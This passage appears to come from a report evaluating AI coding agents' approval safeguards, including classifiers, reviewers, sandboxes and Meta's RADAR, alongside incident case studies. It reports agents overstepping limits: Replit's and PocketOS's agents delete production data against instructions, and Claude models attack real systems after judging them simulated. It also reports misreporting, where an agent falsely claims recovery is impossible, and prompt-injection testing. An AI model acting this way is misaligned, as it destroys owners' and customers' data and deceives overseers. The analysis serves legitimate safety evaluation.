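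The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard, and that the classifier detects plainly dangerous commands much more reliably. It is weaker evidence about how well engineers guard their own production systems. The vendor collected the results, but Anthropic commissioned the study, published it and was about to change the default. A planted command is also easier to spot than real overreach, which tends to look like reasonable problem-solving.

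In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. But the gap suggests that people's attention depends on what they are asked. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when it is easy to change, while permission prompts arrive by the dozen in the middle of other work, and most concern a command that nobody needs to think about.

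Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not overall rates of harm for each mode.

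Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, found the case against constant prompts convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

### Deliberate attacks

Willison worried more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

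This result is weaker evidence for the automatic check than it might seem. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves, since attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts with all permission checks switched off. Ten runs of one scenario are also not independent trials. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on the attack success rate, and this limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source.

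Attacks adapted to the system can do better than a fixed set. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts how, later in August, an outside researcher got past auto mode in three of five runs with one method and in similar proportions with variants of another. The researcher cautioned that such small samples do not give a general success rate, but they do show that the true rate is not zero.

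Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a separate test in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic gave it more information about the surrounding systems, it missed 7%, and some of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Independent researchers tested auto mode on harder cases and got much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target often was not, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs. They ran the requests in isolated copies of a working environment and compared each of the agent's 253 attempted changes with a list of what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of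 the unauthorised changes.

Two separate weaknesses produced that figure. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode never sends to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting an old file from storage, it often edited the project's list of stored files to get the same result. Skipping the check is reasonable for source code, because a programmer can restore it from version control. But when a file controls something outside the project, restoring the text may not restore whatever other systems deleted in response, so version control is a poor reason to skip the check. A better classifier would not fix this, because the tiers are designed so that these edits never reach it.

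The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised changes that reached it and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
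| Real overreach (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, changes the classifier checked (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all changes (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The rows are not a fair ranking of tests, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the spring. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which happens less often in ordinary work. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. The check is good at recognising danger but poor at deciding how far the user's permission extends, so an owner has no single catch rate to put into the threshold formula.

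A check that reads only text can also miss harm that depends on a script the command calls. The same command to clear out old build files can delete disposable files in one project and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the classifier, so their figures describe the design more than the product. On 682 tasks with a hidden hazard, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. When the hazard was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%.

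Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the working environment with no network connection. A separate model then receives a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read a password, and decides whether to keep the result. If it rejects the result, the system restores the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in check with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden ones.

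A model that had the full conversation but no report of effects blocked 62% of the harmless versions of the same tools, because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones. Caper's version, which had the report, blocked 1%. Running such a test before asking a person would usually be worthwhile, since approval took about three seconds and the whole check cost about two cents per task.

A trial run of this kind keeps the action reversible until someone has judged it, so it can't be used for actions with effects outside the sealed copy, such as a payment or a message to a customer. A tool could also behave differently on its second run or when it detects a test.

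### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed security boundary. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project and run local commands but has no network access by default. To act outside the sandbox, it has to request approval. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

The operating environment thus stops the action for review whether or not any model considers it dangerous, and only the decision to let it through requires judgement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals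 and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 83% on real overreach, because the cases are different and nobody has run both systems on the same set. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, compared with 19% when the model had full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published those results.

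OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that gets more context than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the agent's tool outputs and visible messages, though not its private reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. This should help it judge whether a target is the right one, but it also exposes the reviewer to planted text. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse. Keeping the approval this narrow is a sensible way to prevent the agent from stretching it to cover other actions.

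The sandbox boundary also limits what Auto-review can catch, since an agent that deletes the wrong files inside the sandbox never triggers a review. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached its reviewer. Users can also remove the boundary themselves. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, much like Claude Code's users.

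OpenAI has since made Auto-review easier to turn on. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that a release on August 7, 2026 added a single command-line option that hands approvals to it. For agents that it runs internally for long periods, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate identities for agents and activity monitoring. This is consistent with its warning that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

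### Which actions a person should still approve

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode available. In March it acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

Some of Anthropic's customers follow this advice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article from Anthropic, describes two examples. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both exceptions cover actions that are hard to undo or that affect somebody who never agreed to the agent's involvement.

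For everything else, Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 offers some support for having people watch the agent rather than approve each action. Experienced users moved from approving actions towards interrupting the agent. Claude Code users in general most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to notice trouble and intervene.

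However, interrupting an agent can't undo an irreversible action. The same study suggests that an agent could ask before each of these without overloading the user with prompts. At the study's rate of about 0.8% irreversible actions, a user would reach 50 prompts only after some 6,000 actions. The August testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5% by 50 prompts. This calculation is rough, and production work would contain more irreversible actions.

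Showing fewer prompts would not be enough, because even fresh testers approved most dangerous commands. The prompt should also state the consequence, for example that a command will delete three tables from the live database. A trial run can supply that information where its effects stay inside a sealed copy. The automatic check should also stay on when an engineer switches to manual approval for the riskiest work. Currently, that switch turns the classifier off and leaves only the engineer to catch dangerous commands. In the August experiment, 800 of the 1,053 dangerous commands were stopped only by the classifier.

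## Deleted databases and outages caused by agents

A destructive command does lasting damage only if no check blocks it, the agent has a credential that allows the command, and nobody can restore what it destroyed. In the incidents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon in 2025 and 2026, credentials and recovery mattered at least as much as automatic checks. Engineers call the live system that customers use "production", and usually build and test changes in a separate "development" or "staging" copy.

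### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with it. He then declared a freeze, an order to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway and deleted the live database.

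Lemkin had not realised that, at the time, a Replit app had one database for both development and live data, so an agent that could edit test records could also delete real ones.

Even without the freeze, the agent had good reason to stop when its database queries returned nothing. If a database that should hold more than a thousand records seems to hold none, either the query or the data is wrong, and further changes could make matters worse. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later wrote that it had panicked at the empty results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation afterward, with no log of its reasons.

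The Replit agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin nearly missed a working recovery method because he relied on the agent to know about it, so after a deletion it is safer to ask the hosting provider.

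Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18. On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started separating development databases from production ones (SFist, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode in which it can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but noted that users still couldn't enforce a freeze.

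According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, still reach production when the user publishes a new version. Before that happens, Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval, so the user can see the effect on real data before deciding. Some databases remained shared long after the July fix. Under the old system, an app copied from another app used the original's database, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in June 2026.

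### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data on a volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud host Railway. The two most direct accounts come from parties with something at stake. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's version, written after PocketOS had contacted lawyers and before the data was recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's.

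On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

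Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane says every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the live site's domains might not have, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation. Crane's demand for tokens with that limit is therefore reasonable, even if Railway is right about the rest.

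The agent should have stopped at the credential mismatch, and again when it needed a token that nobody had given it. The situation is almost the same as that of the stray administrator's password, where a security boundary should make the agent stop and ask. Its instructions prohibited guessing, and also prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the second rule didn't literally cover it, though the rule's purpose was plain. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so it would not have corrected that assumption.

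The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Much of the loss fell on the rental companies, which had chosen neither the agent nor the token. On Saturday morning, customers arrived for cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

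Railway, which keeps off-site "disaster backups", did recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard, but whether they had survived remains unclear. In ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane had already waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, so most of the recovery time came from the delay in reaching someone who could perform the restoration.

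Railway's support staff already knew about the weakness. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer asked on Railway's support forum for help with a volume that had vanished in the same way. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

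Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company had extended that window to the API after the PocketOS incident. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. The mechanism for delaying deletion already existed, but the agent had used a route that bypassed it. Abdelwahab describes how, under that mechanism, a request marks the volume and calculates a later time for the actual deletion.

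### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. Amazon said the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

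Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. That leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched the request off. The plan to delete and rebuild the environment was itself a reason to stop and ask. That is a reasonable way to repair a test system, but customers using a live system lose it until the new one works.

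Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and reported no lost data. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

The cause is still in dispute. Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The Financial Times attributes it to the agent's decision. Both can be right, since the permissions made the deletion possible and Kiro chose it. Amazon's explanation does not cover why Kiro chose deletion over a smaller repair, and no public evidence shows whether an engineer working by hand would have done the same.

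The number of incidents is also contested. The Financial Times counted at least two at AWS, and Amazon called the claim that a second one had affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". GeekWire published an update in which AWS said the event happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be about where it happened and whom it affected.

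### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages within about a week in early March 2026. Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* reports that shoppers saw wrong delivery times on March 2, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. Three days later, the site and app went down for nearly six hours, which Amazon blamed on an erroneous software deployment. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts that day's reported loss at 6.3 million orders. Restoring the site could not recover orders that shoppers had abandoned or placed elsewhere.

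Amazon links only one of the outages to AI. It says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page in an internal wiki. The engineer made the decision and carried it out with their own permissions. Having a person in the loop didn't help because the engineer acted on the advice without checking it. The page's age was a warning sign, but it is easy to miss when a tool answers confidently and doesn't show its source and date.

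The Financial Times based its account on a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers and an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who ran the meeting. Amazon publicly disputed the report and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

| Question | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public position |
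|---|---|---|
| What part did AI play? | A "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Financial Times) | One recent incident involved an AI tool; none involved AI-written code |
| Must a senior engineer sign off AI-assisted changes? | Yes, for junior and mid-level engineers (Financial Times) | No, and Amazon introduced no new approval rule for engineers using AI tools |
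| What set off the March 2 incident? | The AI tool Q was one of the primary contributors (Business Insider) | In the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed bad advice |
| Was the meeting unusual? | Treadwell asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting (Financial Times) | It was a regular weekly review |

Some of these statements are compatible. "AI-assisted" covers more than "AI-written", since an engineer can write a change by hand on an AI tool's advice. The note described a trend over several months, while Amazon was discussing the recent outages. Q's role on March 2 could be the same bad advice that Amazon describes, though neither source connects the two. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

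The accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Amazon required fuller documentation and additional approvals for code changes. If the approvals apply whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. This explanation is a guess, and it does not account for why the briefing note mentioned AI-assisted changes in particular. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that someone removed a reference to generative AI from a document before the meeting. That may have been done to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment.

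There is less disagreement about how far the damage spread. Amazon acknowledges that its systems let a user error affect more than it should have, and says it has updated its internal guidance. Canadian Occupational Safety reports a 90-day reset of safety practices covering about 335 critical systems.

### Real targets in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and no prompt limited where the model could search. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials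 leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that its targets were real was unambiguous. Cutting off the internet would have prevented all of these intrusions, and Claude Code's automatic classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated. This supports Anthropic's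 decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the Claude Code classifier.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table compares five safeguards across the incidents. Its entries are judgements based on public accounts, because nobody has rerun the Replit, PocketOS or Amazon incidents with the safeguards in place.

| Incident | Instruction | Permission prompt | Narrower credentials | Delayed deletion | Separate backups |
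|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Failed | Probably, since any request during a freeze would stand out | Yes | Yes, if it covered deleted records | Yes, for recovery |
| PocketOS | Failed | Only if it identified the data as live | Yes, if they excluded production | Yes | Yes, for recovery |
| Cost Explorer | Unknown | Unclear, since Kiro asks by default | Yes | Perhaps, if the old environment could be switched back on | Little, since the loss was time |
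| Retail site | Only a warning about old sources | No, since a person made the change | Only if they limited how far a change could spread | No | No, for lost orders |
| Anthropic's tests | Partly | Yes, if someone checked the target | Yes, by closing the network | No | No |

Instructions make a bad action less likely but don't limit the damage if the agent takes it anyway. In Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic also thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But Lemkin's eleven warnings and PocketOS's project rules did not stop the agents. An owner should write such rules but still estimate the possible loss assuming the agent might ignore them.

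A permission prompt for the PocketOS deletion would have shown a long command containing the volume's code. Testers in Anthropic's August experiment approved many dangerous commands, and Crane could easily have approved this one during a routine staging task. Crane proposes confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. The confirmation should use a separate channel, because an agent that can call the API can also type a name. The message should state that the volume holds live data and which service uses it.

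**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. This limits the damage an agent can do, whatever it tries. PocketOS's staging environment gave no protection because the token also worked in production. Separate environments therefore need separate credentials, and production credentials should not be on the machine where the agent works. Railway offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. The connection also has a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

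Least privilege is inconvenient because somebody has to create and renew each narrow token and diagnose jobs that fail for lack of access. One broad token avoids this work until something goes wrong, so hosts should make the narrow token the default.

**Delayed deletion** lowers the rollback cost, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose losing a database costs $2 million, undoing a deletion before it becomes permanent costs $500, and people notice 95% of wrongful deletions in time. The expected loss from a wrongful deletion falls to about $100,000. With a $50 review that catches 80% of errors, the escalation threshold rises from a one in 32,000 chance of error to about one in 1,600, which is still too low for an agent to delete databases alone. If people notice 99.9%, the expected loss is about $2,500 and the threshold is 2.5%.

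A busy production database is likely to be near the higher figure, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. If an agent deleted an archive that someone opens once a month, a 48-hour window could close before anyone noticed, especially over a weekend. Replit allows seven days to recover a whole deleted database, but deleted rows need a different recovery procedure. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting the data, and the agent must not be able to use its credentials to cancel it.

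**Separate backups** help even when the deletion is immediate, as long as the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups. They limit the loss to changes made since the last backup. For PocketOS, that initially meant three months of bookings. An owner who has practised restoring from a backup also knows how long it takes and whom to call, and doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that recovery is impossible.

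For the Amazon incidents, limiting how far a change spreads is more useful than these ways of recovering data, because recovering data can't undo the hours customers spent in an outage. One way to limit the spread is to release the change to a small share of users first.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Incident reports count failures but not the times agents did the same kind of work safely. They also miss many failures. The public knows about Replit and PocketOS because the customers posted about them, and about Amazon's internal discussions because newspapers obtained the documents. If a company quietly restored its database, the public wouldn't know. So nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents delete live data, or whether they do it more often than engineers. That comparison would require counts of both the mistakes and the work done, so Amazon's statement that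 it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools doesn't settle it.

Anthropic's first disclosure is unusual because it gives the total number of test runs reviewed. Six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. But the runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and the review missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. The rate is therefore of little use for estimating the risk in ordinary coding.

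Hosts that delay deletion could publish a more relevant number, the share of agents' deletions that customers cancelled. Their systems already have to record each scheduled deletion and whether the customer cancelled it, but they would also need to label the credentials that agents use. The share would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed in time and include some changes of mind, but it would give owners a first estimate of p for one of the most damaging actions an agent can take.

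## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

At Meta, AI agents help produce code faster than engineers can review it. The number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). It lets some changes "land", or enter the shared codebase, without a human reviewer, and sends the rest to a person.

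RADAR evaluates a finished change, while the checks in Claude Code and Codex evaluate an agent's actions one at a time. For changes from some automated sources, RADAR also uses the outcomes of earlier changes from the same source.

### How a change gets through RADAR

RACER, an AI agent at Meta, works from "runbooks", which are prompts that engineers prepare in advance for one kind of job, such as removing unused code or fixing broken tests. It was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

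RADAR begins by identifying who or what wrote the change, because this determines how much checking it gets.

| Source of the change | Usual risk limit | Does a language model review each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed, fully specified edit | None | No; Meta approves the script once |
| RACER runbook on the trusted list | Safest 50% of changes | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI sources | Safest 20% | Yes |
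| Human engineer | Safest 5% | Yes |

People face the strictest limit, presumably because an engineer's next change could be almost anything, while a runbook repeats the same narrow task.

The change must then meet fixed rules. It can't touch open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or code that needs an additional review. If a person wrote the change, they must belong to an on-call rotation and have either a suitable job or a recent history of changes.

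Next, RADAR compares the change's Diff Risk Score with the limit for its source ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change). If the score is low enough, a language model reviews the change. It approves the change only if every edit is in a category Meta considers safe (such as removing unused code or adding tests), it finds no sign of danger (such as logic errors or exposed passwords), and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Since coding agents' confidence in finished patches has been a poor guide to whether the patches work, the list of safe categories is probably a more useful safeguard than the confidence score.

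If an automated change passes, it lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Each runbook also has a daily cap, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. An engineer whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change passes a stricter set of checks, it can skip that later review. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

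Each organisation within Meta can adjust the limits. One has relaxed its risk limit for automated changes so far that the score effectively no longer filters them, so the language model's review matters much more there.

### What the Diff Risk Score predicts

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a fault serious enough to disrupt a live service. Meta developed it to loosen code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it restricted changes. Before that, experts listed the parts of the codebase they considered most important. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) found that these lists would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 61%, using facts such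 as past incidents in the same files and the number of files changed. In the winter 2023 freeze, Meta used this model to hold back 16% of changes. The company landed 42% more changes than in the previous year and had 52% fewer outages, though other differences between the two years may have affected these results.

The score now comes from a version of Meta's language model Llama. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained it on past changes, each labeled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if not. The model takes a new change's title, test plan and edited code as input, and the score is its predicted probability that the label is 1. The researchers tested it on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents.

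| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The safest half of changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, or about one incident per 2,600 changes, compared with about one per 335 in the riskiest half.

Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) lists 19 uses for the company's risk tools, and other companies are trying similar tools. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, caught 79% of risky changes in data from 2024, and that 93% of its warnings were correct. A trial during live events was planned but had not yet taken place.

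Because RADAR's limits are percentiles, the score has to rank changes well but doesn't have to be calibrated. But a percentile doesn't cap the risk itself. If code became riskier across the company and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half would still qualify. The 2024 model was also trained on changes that closed before May 2023, when coding agents were rare, so Meta has to keep checking that it ranks agents' changes properly.

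### How a runbook earns and loses automatic approval

A RACER runbook qualifies on its record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts (changes that someone later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers, and landed enough changes to make these figures meaningful. The paper doesn't give thresholds for "few" or "enough".

An incident-free record is weak evidence that a small runbook is safe. By the rule of three, it takes almost 7,800 incident-free changes to show that a runbook's incident rate is below one in 2,600. A runbook that lands ten changes a day would have only 600 after 60 days, enough to show that its rate is below about one in 200. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they reveal a bad runbook sooner.

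The rejections also matter because a new runbook builds its record while people are still reviewing its changes, so a lack of incidents partly reflects the reviewers' work. If reviewers had to reject many changes to prevent incidents, the runbook isn't ready to land changes without review.

One incident breaks the 60-day condition. Meta also keeps a denylist that permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Two runbooks can make identical edits and get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. The denylist may sometimes block a good runbook, but the only consequence is that people keep reviewing its changes.

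One weakness of this system is that it keeps a record for each runbook, though the fault may lie in the model that runs it. In that case, other runbooks that use the same model keep their approval until they cause incidents too. Changing the model could also make a good record out of date, but the published criteria do not restart the 60 days when the model changes.

### Results and the problem of selection

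RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. The changes RADAR reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. The median review time, including the wait, was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes.

The paper also reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%". This is impossible, since a fall of 100% would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%.

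RADAR selected changes that were unlikely to cause incidents, so its incident rate does not show that it reviews code better than people do. In Abreu and colleagues' test, where all the changes had been through Meta's ordinary human review, the safest half caused incidents about an eighth as often as the riskiest half. Selection by risk score could therefore account for much of the gap in incident rates. RADAR's stricter limits, its exclusion of sensitive code and the simplicity of many runbook jobs would widen that gap. The language model may also have stopped some bad changes, but these figures don't show how much it contributed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

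The rates are also calculated per change reviewed, including changes that never landed. If only landed changes could cause incidents and every change in the comparison group landed, the true incident ratio would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50, and the revert ratio would be just over a half instead of a third.

Meta relaxed one of RADAR's risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which the approval rate was about 60%. The paper does not give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. It also gives incident and revert rates only for all 535,290 changes combined. That average could easily hide a higher rate among the newly eligible changes, so separate figures for them are needed to support the claim that safety held steady.

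Random assignment would give a much better answer, and Meta has used it for its riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. An additional reviewer and a warning before landing raised by 9.56% the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. In a similar trial of RADAR, Meta would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare incidents between the two halves.

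RADAR could be worth using even if it reviews code no better than people do. Suppose a human review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors. Abreu and colleagues' incident rates are for changes that people had already reviewed, so without review they would be about five times as high. Reviewing a change from the safest half would then pay for itself only if an incident cost more than about $32,000. For the riskiest half, the threshold is about $4,000, so reviewers do much more good there. This estimate leaves out the other benefits of review, such as catching smaller faults and teaching engineers about each other's code.

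The catch rate may also be much lower than 80% for the incidents that RADAR let through. A brief note in the paper seems to mean that experts examined all of them and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any. But the experts were judging in hindsight, and probably from a small number of cases. At the 2023 rate of 0.17%, the same number of ordinary changes would have caused about 900 incidents, and a fiftieth of that is 18.

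### Staged release

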